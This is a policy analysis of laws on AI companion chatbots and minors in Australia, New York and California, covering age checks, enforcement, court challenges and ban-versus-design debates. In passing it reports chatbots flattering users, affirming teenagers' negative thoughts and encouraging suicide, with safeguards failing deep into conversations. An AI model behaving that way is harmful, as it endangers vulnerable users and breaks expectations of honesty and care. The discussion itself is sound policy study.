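Australia's rules for chatbots are narrower than New York's or California's, and they are already in force. Industry drafted the codes, which became legally enforceable when eSafety registered them. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, a companion that can generate sexually explicit, high-impact violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is 18 or older before providing that material. The service can check when the user logs in or only when the user asks for it.

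eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, a factsheet, explains that companies can choose their method of age assurance and need not ask for government ID. eSafety named chatbots that generate such material among its first enforcement priorities for 2026. Penalties of up to A$49.5 million apply to companies that breach a direction to comply, so a company normally gets a formal instruction before it risks a fine.

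These codes regulate content and do not address attachment. A companion that avoids the restricted material could comply even if it tells a 13-year-old every night that it loves her and remembers everything she has said. The same chatbot would break New York's law in at least three ways.

### From full bans to rules for everyone

The table orders the rules by how much they restrict minors. The first row is a New York toy bill that City & State (2026) reported on in June.

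| Rule | Status | What minors lose | What changes for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York toy bill | Bill, June 2026 | Toys with chatbots, for five years | They cannot buy the toys either |
| GUARD Act | On the Senate calendar in May 2026 | AI companions | They must prove their age to use companions |
| California's AB 1064 | Vetoed in 2025 | Companions foreseeably capable of listed harms | Nothing directly |
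| New York's S9051B | In force from January 2027 | Twelve features | They lose the same features until they prove their age |
| Adam's Law | Mostly from July 2027 | Fourteen behaviours, plus memory, notifications and extra time unless a parent agrees | They may get the child version if the company doesn't check ages |
| Australia's codes | In force since March 2026 | Sexual, violent and self-harm material | They may have to prove their age to see that material |
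| New York's 2025 law and the remaining parts of SB 243 | In force | Nothing | They get the same notices and crisis referrals as minors |

Ranking these laws by how much access minors will actually lose might change their order. A strict rule that companies ignore restricts minors' access less than a mild rule that they follow, as Australia's social media law has shown.

### Do design rules work?

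New York's law and Adam's Law have not taken effect, so neither has produced results. The closest evidence comes from safety features on social media, time limits on apps and the few studies of how chatbots behave. This evidence helps show whether companies build working safeguards, whether children stay within them, and whether the safeguards help.

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) used test accounts to check 47 of Instagram's safety tools. Thirty no longer existed or did not work, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as advertised. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked on the tests with academic researchers and child-safety groups. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts. The groups, which include the Molly Rose Foundation, campaign for stricter rules, so they have a reason to look for failures. But a third party can easily repeat this kind of test without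 the company's help. The test cannot show how many teenagers were harmed when a tool failed.

Time limits reduce use more when people set their own. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that became public through a lawsuit by Kentucky and were reported by NPR in 2024. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Those who could set their own daily limits spent about 16% less time on social media, browsing and video apps.

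California's limits differ from TikTok's because teenagers cannot override them, and from those in the experiment because teenagers did not choose them, as the adults did. China's gaming limits are a closer comparison, because the government imposed them and players could not simply click past them. Wang estimates that they reduced minors' time online, but they were much stricter than California's limit of two hours a day. If few teenagers spend more than two hours a day with one company's chatbots, California's limit will change average use little, although it could still matter a great deal to the heaviest users.

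Ambrose argues that policymakers should promote parental controls and targeted safeguards, and that many chatbot bills copy approaches that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. But parental controls depend on parents knowing what to control, and most Australian parents whose child had used a companion did not know about it. Adam's Law largely avoids this problem by making the protected settings the default. Parents need to act only if they want to loosen the settings, block a younger child's access or receive alerts. Some will loosen them, just as some Australian parents helped their children keep social media accounts.

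There is better evidence that a chatbot's style affects how children feel about it. New York and California both bar chatbots from claiming to have feelings, and children in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt less close to a chatbot that said it had none. These rules may weaken attachment, but that would not necessarily make children happier or safer.

If three weeks with Replika made no measurable difference to adults' loneliness, removing some of a companion's features for three weeks probably wouldn't either. Any benefit from design mandates is more likely to come from reducing dangerous conversations between companions and a small number of vulnerable children, and it would not show up in a study of average wellbeing.

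Adam's Law will produce new evidence, but much of it will stay private. Auditors must document the tests companies ran to see whether their safeguards worked. The public will get only a high-level summary, while the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. New York's rules start six months before California's, so researchers could learn more by comparing young users in the two states during that time, much as Brown and colleagues did with adult sites. That would work only if companies did not apply New York's rules nationwide from the start.

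### Where encouragement becomes flattery

Both states have good reason to bar chatbots from flattering minors, because a chatbot that praises everything can keep a teenager talking and encourage bad ideas. But teachers and parents also use praise to encourage children, so a company has to know which kind is illegal before it can write an instruction for its chatbot.

New York bars outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word. The newsletter article *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final version has no such limit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that New York's categories are "broadly worded and somewhat undefined".

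In its summary of the Assembly debate, Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, defines sycophancy more narrowly as "repeated, uncritical reinforcement". The phrase does not appear in the law, and it is unclear from the summary whether the sponsor used it. California's more precise wording bars "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

The table applies these three standards to some invented replies. The verdicts are judgments about the wording, since no court has ruled on it.

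| What the chatbot does | New York's text | The gloss from the debate | California's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a pupil who solved a problem that the method was clever | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tells a pupil who got it wrong that he is brilliant at maths | Probably barred | Allowed if it happens once | Probably barred |
| Calls every essay a student submits outstanding, including the bad ones | Barred | Barred | Barred |
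| Agrees with a teenager, night after night, that all her friends secretly hate her | Probably barred as sycophancy | Barred | Not covered by the flattery rule |

The first row shows the problem with New York's wording. Most people would not call deserved praise flattery, but a company facing $25,000 per violation might not rely on that. The Business Council raised a similar case about the rule on personal opinions, in which a tutor says "I think you did a great job on that answer". That rule is still in the final law, so the reply could be unlawful both as an opinion and as flattery.

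In the last row, New York's vaguer wording works better because it covers a reply that agrees with the user without praising anything, which is sycophantic but not flattering. Such agreement is more dangerous than excessive praise, and it is close to the pattern that Kim and colleagues described in the widely reported suicide cases, where chatbots affirmed users' negative thoughts. California's more precise rule against excessive praise does not cover it, so the state would have to rely on its other rules, such as the one against encouraging self-harm, which might not apply until the conversation had become much worse. However, New York's wording could also restrict ordinary encouragement.

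One solution is to define sycophancy by how much a chatbot's responses vary with the merits of what users say or submit. Testers could give a chatbot 100 essays that teachers had rated good and 100 they had rated poor. If it calls 90 of the good essays and 85 of the poor ones excellent, its praise hardly depends on the work, so it is flattering its users. A chatbot that praises 90 of the good essays but only ten of the poor ones is encouraging good work. To test agreement in the same way, test users could make true and false complaints about their friends, and testers could count how often the chatbot sides with each kind.

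New York's attorney general could adopt such a standard, because the law lets her write the rules needed to enforce it. A company would then know what to measure before release, and an occasional kind word would not put it at risk. The test would work less well for conversations about feelings, which have no teacher's grade to compare with. If a shy 13-year-old says she finally spoke up in class, nobody can measure how much praise she deserves.

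## Whether age limits on chatbots can be enforced

Nearly every rule on chatbots and minors depends on the company knowing which of its users are minors. New York and California let a company avoid determining ages by giving everyone the restricted version, but a company that sells companionship to adults will usually prefer to check ages. Age checks misclassify some minors and some adults, and they help only if a regulator can get companies to use them. Australia has been trying to get social media companies to use them for a year and chatbot companies for nine months.

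### How each kind of age check works

Ticking a box marked "I am 18 or older" is no longer enough to meet Australia's content codes. eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* lists the acceptable methods: matching a photo ID, estimating age from a face, checking a credit card, using a digital identity wallet, asking a parent, or having AI estimate age from other data. A service should offer more than one.

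**Self-declaration** collects only a date of birth, so it stops only children who answer honestly. An honest answer does tell the company that the user is a child, but some social media platforms disregarded it. According to EducationHQ, eSafety found in March 2026 that these platforms had encouraged children who had declared themselves under age to try an age check anyway.

**Face estimation** uses software trained on photos of people whose ages are known. The user takes a selfie or a short video, and the software estimates their age without identifying them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six such programs in 2024 and found an average error of 3.1 years on visa photos, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for female faces. Newer programs are probably more accurate, but even an average error of one year is a problem for a rule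 that treats 15- and 16-year-olds differently.

Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial tested more than 60 products and concluded in 2025 that age checks could be effective while protecting privacy. During the trial, the Australian public broadcaster ABC reported that face scans estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. Both results can be right, because software that easily distinguishes a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old can still be poor at distinguishing a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

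The ABC's figure allows a rough estimate of how scans perform near an age limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, 85% of them fall within 1.44 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 12.5 months. The table uses this estimate to show how often a single scan would pass people of different ages.

| True age | Passes if the estimate must be 16 or over | Passes if the estimate must be 18 or over |
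|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3% | Almost never |
| 15 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 15½ | 32% | 1% |
| 16½ | 68% | 7% |
| 17 | 83% | 17% |
| 18 | 97% | 50% |
| 19 | 99.8% | 83% |

Requiring an estimated age of 18 when the legal limit is 16 would keep out nearly all 15-year-olds, but it would also stop most 16- and 17-year-olds, who are legally allowed in. A companion service with a limit of 18 would similarly have to require an estimate of about 20 to keep out nearly all 17-year-olds, and would then stop most 18- and 19-year-olds and about a third of 20-year-olds. Real errors also don't fit a bell curve neatly, since the ABC found teenagers whom the scans had placed in their twenties and thirties.

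On this model, a single scan would pass about 20% of 14- and 15-year-olds at a limit of 16. In the Pureprofile survey of Australian teenagers, close to half of the under-16s who had taken a face scan said that it had judged them to be over 16. Boasting may explain some of the difference, but children outside a trial can also change the lighting, wear make-up, ask an older sibling to take the scan or try again.

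**Estimation from behaviour** infers age from account activity instead of a selfie. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta's software scans posts, bios and captions for clues such as birthday parties or school grades. OpenAI began using a similar method in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its software considers how long an account has existed, what time of day the person uses it, how that use changes over time and what age the user gave. When the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the under-18 settings. An adult wrongly given these settings can send a selfie to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI gave no error rate in its announcement. Character.AI said in 2025 that it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona.

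Chatbots have more evidence of a user's age than a photo-sharing app does, because users tell them about homework, parents and teachers. But the software needs some history to estimate age well, and a new account provides little. A child who chats on a parent's account also looks partly like an adult.

**Identity documents** give an exact date of birth. The service usually compares the photo on the ID with a selfie, so that a child cannot use a photo of a parent's driving licence. Many 16-year-olds have no photo ID, so this method suits a limit of 18 better than a limit of 16. A credit card is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the user has access to an adult's card. A digital identity wallet can in principle confirm that someone is over 18 without sharing their name or birth date.

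**Checks by app stores or devices** would establish a person's age once and pass an age band to every app, so users wouldn't have to prove their age to dozens of companies. Meta and Pornhub's owner support this approach, and California's new chatbot law relies mainly on such signals. Meta would benefit because the cost and much of the legal risk would move to Apple and Google. The checks are weaker on shared devices, where a child using a parent's tablet would be assigned the parent's age, and on websites, because a companion that runs in a browser doesn't go through an app store.

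| Method | What the checker receives | How a minor gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth | Types a false one |
| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | Looks older, tries again or uses an older person's face |
| Behaviour | Records of use, and possibly conversations | Opens a new account or uses an adult's |
| Photo ID | Name, date of birth, photo, document number | Uses an older lookalike's document |
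| Credit card | Card details | Borrows a card |
| App store or device | An age or age band | Uses an adult's device |

### What the errors do at scale

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to a companion service for adults, and 100,000 of them are minors. If the service uses a face check that passes 15% of minors and wrongly stops 10% of adults, it will admit 15,000 minors and stop 90,000 adults. Both rates are invented to illustrate how large the problem could be.

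15% × 100,000 = 15,000 minors get in  
10% × 900,000 = 90,000 adults face a second check

The check has also stopped 85,000 minors, so 175,000 people have to take another step, such as showing ID. Slightly more than half of them (90,000) are adults. If one in five of these adults refuses to hand over a document, 18,000 adults lose the service. If one in 20 of the stopped minors gets through with someone else's document, another 4,250 minors get in, for a total of 19,250.

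The result changes a great deal with the details.

| Version of the check | Minors who pass the face check | Adults it stops |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 15,000 | 90,000 |
| Three attempts allowed | Up to about 38,600 | As few as 900 |
| Half of minors pass, roughly as Australian teenagers report | 50,000 | Not known |
| Stricter setting: 2% of minors pass, 30% of adults stopped | 2,000 | 270,000 |

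The second row assumes the attempts are independent, so a minor fails all three 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61% of the time and gets through the other 39%. The same face tends to get a similar estimate each time, so the share of minors who get through would be lower than 39% unless they change something between attempts. Retries matter because eSafety's March review found that some platforms in Australia let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed.

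Misclassifying an adult as a minor does less harm under a design mandate than under an access restriction. An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager can still use it, with more limits on sexual content and role-play. Under the federal GUARD Act, an adult who fails the age check and will not show ID could not use an AI companion at all. A company can therefore make its age check stricter under a design mandate before adult customers object.

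### Privacy costs

The most accurate age checks also collect the most sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that an attack by hackers on a company handling its customer support may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. In the worked example, 175,000 people would be asked for ID.

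An ID check poses a greater privacy risk on a companion app than on a chat platform or a pornography site, because the company may hold months of a user's private conversations and the check can attach a legal name to them. Having a separate company do the check reduces that risk if it passes on only a yes or no and deletes everything else, as New York will require.

Australian law lets a platform accept government ID as proof of age only if it also offers another way to prove it. Newsday's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026), an Associated Press report, overstates this rule as a flat ban on demanding ID. Services must also keep data collection to a minimum and follow the Privacy Act, and Australia's privacy regulator is due to finish a separate code on children's data by 10 December 2026.

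Preventing evasion, however, makes enforcement more intrusive. eSafety expects services to detect VPNs, and suggests using device data, behavioural signals and other persistent identifiers, as well as looking for suspicious changes of IP address. Because a service does not yet know which users are children, it has to monitor everyone. eSafety points out that many companies already do so for advertising, which makes the extra intrusion smaller but not necessarily welcome.

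### A year of enforcement in Australia

eSafety published its first full compliance review of the under-16 account law in March 2026 and opened investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Besides the repeated checks, it found that platforms made it hard to report an underage account, particularly for parents, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* (2026). The regulator was assessing each company's systems, not counting individual accounts. It had taken no enforcement action by then, but aimed to finish at least some of the investigations and decide what to do by the middle of the year.

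A bill the Australian government announced in June 2026 would double the maximum fine and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*. Internal documents matter because the law requires "reasonable steps". An email in which a manager rejects an engineer's proposal to block repeated attempts would be much better evidence of a breach than a survey showing that children got through.

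News reports disagree about the size of the new fine. In November the Associated Press still gave the old maximum of A$49.5 million. *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, gave A$99 million. *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a Ukrainian report from InternetUA that draws on Bloomberg, gave A$109.2 million and said the increase had already happened. The two higher figures probably differ because Australian law sets fines in penalty units, whose dollar value rises with inflation. The old maximum was 150,000 units of A$330. Doubling it makes 300,000 units, worth A$99 million at the old value and A$109.2 million if a unit is now worth A$364.

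In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, named the five services as targets for a Federal Court case. She said the eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was using her new powers to prepare it, but nobody had filed it. In early December Smalley said the investigation was still under way. A year after the law began, and about six months after eSafety had hoped to decide, no court had ruled on what counts as reasonable steps.

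The companies say they are complying and cite the accounts they have closed. Their best defence may come from a government lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, who told the High Court in November that it was unclear whether children remained on social media because age-check technology was weak or because platforms had failed to use it properly. If the technology is to blame, a platform can argue that it did what was possible. The repeated attempts are harder to excuse, because platforms could limit them with existing technology.

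### Chatbots, app stores and search engines

Chatbots are an enforcement priority under Australia's content codes, but eSafety's best-documented action against companion services is still the set of questions it sent to four of them in October 2025. In May 2026 it used a stronger power under the codes, a formal direction to comply, but sent the direction to a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images, and not to a companion service (eSafety, 2026).

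A foreign company may ignore a regulator, but it usually needs other companies to reach its users. In March eSafety said it might act against "gatekeeper services" such as app stores and search engines, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). Under the codes, search engines have also had to check the ages of logged-in users since 27 June 2026, and since 9 September app stores have had to check a user's age before allowing the download of an app rated R18+, Australia's adults-only classification.

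In the clearest case of an app store cutting off a companion, Apple removed the role-play app Talkie worldwide after reporters asked it for comment, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). The reporters, from the ABC and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism, had collected accounts from Australian and American parents who found sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. The app belongs to the Chinese company MiniMax, which runs it through a subsidiary in Singapore. It had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). Within days of the removal, Talkie had blocked web users in Australia and Britain, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked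 in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026).

Apple took a few days to remove Talkie from its App Store, which the codes had not achieved in more than eight months. The app's 18+ label there had not kept children out, and the reports do not mention an order from eSafety. Google Play, where people had downloaded Talkie more than 50 million times, still offered it that week. Copies already on iPhones kept working, according to *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), and the children most attached to their characters would already have had the app.

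Australia's newest law may give eSafety more means of enforcement. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care, which makes technology companies responsible for preventing online harm, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Earlier that month the lower house added a duty to protect children from chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, but did not bar children from chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The new Act also lets eSafety order the removal or blocking of apps and websites, but Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* describes that power as covering services used mainly to make fake nude images. That power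 seems not to cover a companion app that ignores letters from Australia.

### The High Court challenge

Australia's High Court could strike down all or part of the country's account law. The online forum Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, have asked it to overturn the law, and all seven judges heard the two cases on 3 and 4 November 2026. The court's page on *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia* listed no judgment a month later, and the Associated Press expected a ruling to take months.

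Australia's constitution contains no general right to free speech, but the High Court has long held that it implies a freedom of political communication. Carson and Stone (2026), in *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*, explain that both sides appear to accept that the law burdens this freedom and that protecting children is a legitimate aim. They dispute whether the law is proportionate, so the judges must ask whether it is reasonably effective, whether an obvious and practical alternative would restrict communication less, and whether the benefit outweighs the burden.

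The government called the burden "indirect" and "modest", since children can still see some content without an account and the law does not favour any political view. It listed seven risks from the design of social media, including addictive use, lost sleep, depression and suicidal thoughts. Reddit's lawyer called the ban "ill-targeted" and "over broad", and said Reddit should never have been on the list. Two 15-year-olds joined the Digital Freedom Project's case but withdrew over concerns that they might have to pay legal costs if it failed, according to *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), from the American network ABC News.

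A weakly enforced law that leaves most children on social media restricts their speech very little, but it also does little for their health. Lloyd told the judges that the law had proven positive effects, but eSafety's own survey does not support that claim, since it found no significant change in children's wellbeing. The government can reasonably reply that the effect may grow as younger children reach their teens without accounts.

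France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law in August because the law did not distinguish well enough between types of platform. Australia's law covers only services with certain design features, which Carson and Stone think may answer that objection. More than 140 academics have signed a statement against the ban, arguing that platforms should have to redesign their products instead. If the judges considered redesign an obvious and practical alternative, that would count against the ban.

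A ruling against the government would not automatically undo the rules on chatbots. The content codes restrict pornography and self-harm material, which carry much less political communication than a social network does. A ban on general-purpose chatbots for minors would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because teenagers use them to learn about news and elections.

### American courts

The leading US decision on age checks supports them, but it concerns pornography. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law for adult sites by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that a state may keep children from sexual material that is obscene for them, and that requiring proof of age burdens adults only incidentally. It therefore applied an intermediate standard of review, which the law met.

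Most companion conversations are not obscene, so a law barring minors from companions altogether resembles California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The court held that minors have free-speech rights and that a state cannot create a new category of speech that is off-limits only to them. On that reasoning, New York could defend its rule against sexually explicit output more easily than its rule against expressing personal opinions.

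All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of the lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage Character.AI user. If other judges agreed, legislators could regulate companions much as they regulate toys or cars. But this was one trial judge's ruling, and the parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed it.

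How ages are checked also matters. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor could download any app. He compared it to making bookshops check the age of every customer at the door. A single check by the app store is the most convenient kind for users, but they must pass it to get any app, including newspapers, games and prayer apps. A state that uses such a check to keep minors off a few AI companions has to justify that wider burden.

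### Small providers abroad

A company with offices, staff and advertisers in Australia has a lot to lose by ignoring eSafety. A small company in another country may have nothing there except users. It can block Australians, as Chub AI did, which keeps out adults as well as children and loses the company little revenue if Australia is a small market. It can also ignore the rules, as some large pornography sites did when American states began to require age checks.

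AI companions are easier to set up than social networks, which need many users before anyone wants to join. A founder can rent a language model from another company, write a few characters and launch, so a new service can easily replace one that is closed. Regulators can respond by targeting the businesses these services depend on. Australia's codes already apply to hosting companies, app stores, search engines and internet providers. Acting through any one of these removes some users, but not all.

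How much this matters depends on how hard teenagers will look for other services. British children who visited one pornography site typically went on to others. A teenager who has lost a favourite character could likewise look for it elsewhere, though a copy on another service would not have access to their past conversations.

### Models on a user's own device

Some chatbots run without a company that could check users' ages. Several companies publish the files of their language models for anyone to download. A person can run one on a home computer with free software, give it a name and a personality, and talk to it without an account or an internet connection. Other users publish versions with the safety training removed. A teenager who runs a companion at home is also its provider, so regulators have no company to fine.

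The technical barrier is modest. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, takes up about 4 gigabytes if each is stored in 4 bits:

8,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4,000,000,000 bytes

The model is about the size of a film file. A recent laptop can run it, and smaller models fit on a phone. Models of this size are less convincing in conversation than leading commercial chatbots, but role-play does not require advanced reasoning.

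Regulators still have some influence over how people get these models. Australia's codes cover platforms that distribute AI models and the makers of devices and operating systems. A platform could check ages before allowing downloads of a model meant for sexual role-play, and an operating system could block the installation of companion software on a child's device. Neither step would affect files that a friend passes on, or a computer that a parent has set up as an adult's.

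For now this is probably a small part of the problem. A teenager has to know that such models exist, find one, install the software and accept a slower or duller companion, while most of those who stayed on social media just kept their old accounts. But this route would appeal most to the few determined teenagers, and logs and surveys of commercial services would not count them.

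## How far the lessons carry over to AI companions

A ban that some determined teenagers get around could still be worth having if it protected the rest better than a design mandate would. People who want to protect minors disagree about whether it would, largely because some blame the relationship with a chatbot itself and others blame particular features. A third group thinks most of the proposed laws, whether bans or design mandates, would do children more harm than good.

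### The case for keeping minors off companions

Supporters of a ban argue that no redesign could make a companion safe for a child. *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, describes three harms. Some companions lack guardrails and have encouraged suicide. Companies design companions to keep users coming back, with flattery and constant messages. And because a companion is always available and never judges, teenagers may prefer it to friendships, which take more effort. Crisis protocols can supply missing guardrails, and rules on flattery can make a companion less addictive, but according to the commentary, only a ban also makes sure that children form relationships with people first.

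The commentary proposes treating companions like medicines, which American regulators keep off the market until trials show that they are safe and effective. Companies would have to prove that companions are safe, and the thin evidence on minors would be a reason to wait. But a flat age limit, unlike drug approval, gives a company no way to get its companion approved for 15-year-olds by showing that it helps them.

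Distrust of the companies is another reason. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames smartphones for much of teenagers' distress, and his colleague Zach Rausch write in the newsletter After Babel that many social media companies are now building chatbots for children and cannot be trusted to make them safe. Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, told the Senate that "minor tweaks or voluntary industry commitments" would not solve the problem. Testers found Instagram safety tools missing or broken, which supports this view.

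Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsor the GUARD Act, and Representatives Valerie Foushee and Blake Moore introduced a House version on 30 April 2026, according to Foushee's office (*Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

Common Sense Media's positions show how far the two camps overlap. In *AI Companions Decoded*, the group said that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions, and its chief executive, James Steyer, said that companies design them to create attachment and dependency. In May 2026 Steyer praised two California bills because they "go after the design", according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). One of them became Adam's Law, which lets minors keep using companions. The group also backed New York's law and wrote a ballot initiative with OpenAI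 that would strictly limit minors' use of companions. It seems to think design mandates are worth having even though it would prefer that minors not use companions.

### The case for design rules

Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist at Florida Atlantic University, makes the fullest argument for design rules in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (2026). He says child-safety policy has focused for thirty years on who is talking to a child online. That focus suits social media, where the danger is another person, but a chatbot has no other person behind it. He accepts that companion apps need strict rules of their own, because their makers build them to simulate a relationship. In a national survey he ran with Justin Patchin, 60% of teenage users of conversational AI turned to it for friendship and 49% for emotional support.

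Hinduja's main example is Adam Raine, whose conversations with ChatGPT reportedly began with homework and turned into confiding over several months. ChatGPT's safeguards reportedly worked early in a session and failed later. Keeping Adam off companion apps would not have prevented these conversations, because ChatGPT is not sold as a companion app. Hinduja therefore wants the law to regulate how chatbots behave deep into a conversation. Under his proposal, they could not discourage users from leaving, ask them to keep secrets from trusted adults or engage in romantic role-play with minors. Companies would have to test long conversations as well as opening exchanges.

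He also expects a ban to hide teenagers' use, because they would turn to models running on their own devices or to offshore services with no guardrails. He would rather have a flawed market that researchers can study.

Some of his criticism of the GUARD Act goes too far. He says the Senate's definition of a companion would cover any assistant with a name, and any assistant once a teenager typed that she had had a bad day. But the definition also requires the chatbot to simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction, and a name alone does not meet the bill's test for personas. He is right that "emotional interaction" is vague, since a sympathetic reply to the teenager might be one.

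JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, goes further than Hinduja. Its report *AI Chatbots* (2026) concludes that policy cannot usefully separate companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the language models and design features that both share. The report cites a survey in which 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. It recommends rules on design features, with protection from extreme harms for users of every age. The commission concedes that researchers have not shown that particular features cause harm across the population, but argues that legislators waited too long for such proof about social media while companies kept the relevant data to themselves.

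### The case against both

Besides bans and age checks, Ambrose opposes content restrictions, time limits and rules aimed at sycophancy, which covers much of what New York and California have enacted. She supports some regulation, including rules for conversations about suicide. Her main proposal is a "child flag", a setting that parents can switch on when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child, and adults would not have to prove anything. Parents could decide on time limits and other settings for their family.

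The strongest part of this case is that children would lose the benefits of companions. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) says that minors use companions for advice, for practising social skills and for fun, and that most treat them as a tool. Some support comes from a Common Sense Media survey, reported by JCOTS, in which nearly 40% of teenage companion users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with AI. This result is self-reported, and the survey defined companions broadly.

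Civil-liberties and free-market groups also raise objections about speech and privacy. *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, from the free-market think tank R Street, says that every chatbot user would have to submit to a face scan or upload ID. EFF's *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026) warned two days before the Senate committee vote that the bill could put age gates on search engines that use AI. The committee then narrowed the bill, so these objections now apply with less force to the Senate version, though the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) was still attacking the old definition four days after the vote. The objections still fit the House bill, which Hinduja says kept the broader language.

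Parental control is the weakest part of the alternative, since many parents do not know that their child uses a companion. JCOTS also heard that some existing controls do not work well for parents, who have to manage different settings on each product.

### What changes between the precedents and companions

#### Nobody can hold a chatbot

Schools can take students' phones during the school day and block chatbots on their own networks. Hinduja reports that Denver's public schools moved last winter to block students' access to ChatGPT. But most companion use takes place at home, where a ban would depend on companies checking ages, as in Australia's social media law.

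This makes a companion ban less likely to work than a phone ban. The evidence is fairly firm, since school bans reduced phone use while most Australian under-16s stayed on social media. Companions are easier to regulate in one respect, because a service that has to recognise its users can check their ages when it identifies them.

#### Companions do not depend on friends

Teenagers stayed on social media partly because their friends did. Sunstein, in *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*, compares such services to products that people buy but wish did not exist. A teenager may want everyone to leave TikTok and still be unwilling to be the only one to leave.

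An AI companion does not become less useful when other people stop using it. In the invented school year, some teenagers went back to social media because too few others had left. Companion users would not have that reason to return, so if a ban got a quarter of them to stop, that quarter might stay away. This is an inference from how companions work, and the evidence for it is weak because nobody has published a study that followed teenagers after they lost one.

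*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, points out that companion use is not entirely solitary. Teenagers share their characters and funny conversations on TikTok, so peer influence would still work against a ban.

The other reason is that attachment to the companion itself can keep a user there. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a companion although they knew it was artificial. The team searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study cannot show how common these feelings are. But it suggests that the most attached users would try hardest to regain access.

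The absence of friends on AI companions also weakens one argument for a law. Many parents want a rule for everyone because taking away TikTok may cut their child off from classmates. Losing an AI companion doesn't have that effect, so the case for a ban has to rest on harm or on parents' lack of knowledge.

#### Substitutes are easy to find

Unlike TikTok, AI companions have many close alternatives. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies 152 apps on Google Play that people could use for companionship, 79 of them with at least a million downloads. The count includes general-purpose assistants that allow open-ended chat, and many teenagers already use such an assistant for homework.

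A ban is less likely to reduce companionship with AI if teenagers can move to substitutes. There is firm evidence that substitutes exist, but little evidence that teenagers would move to them. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many of them tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, lists a community called CharacterAIrunaways and quotes a user asking for a good alternative. Neither study measured how many people switched or focused on minors.

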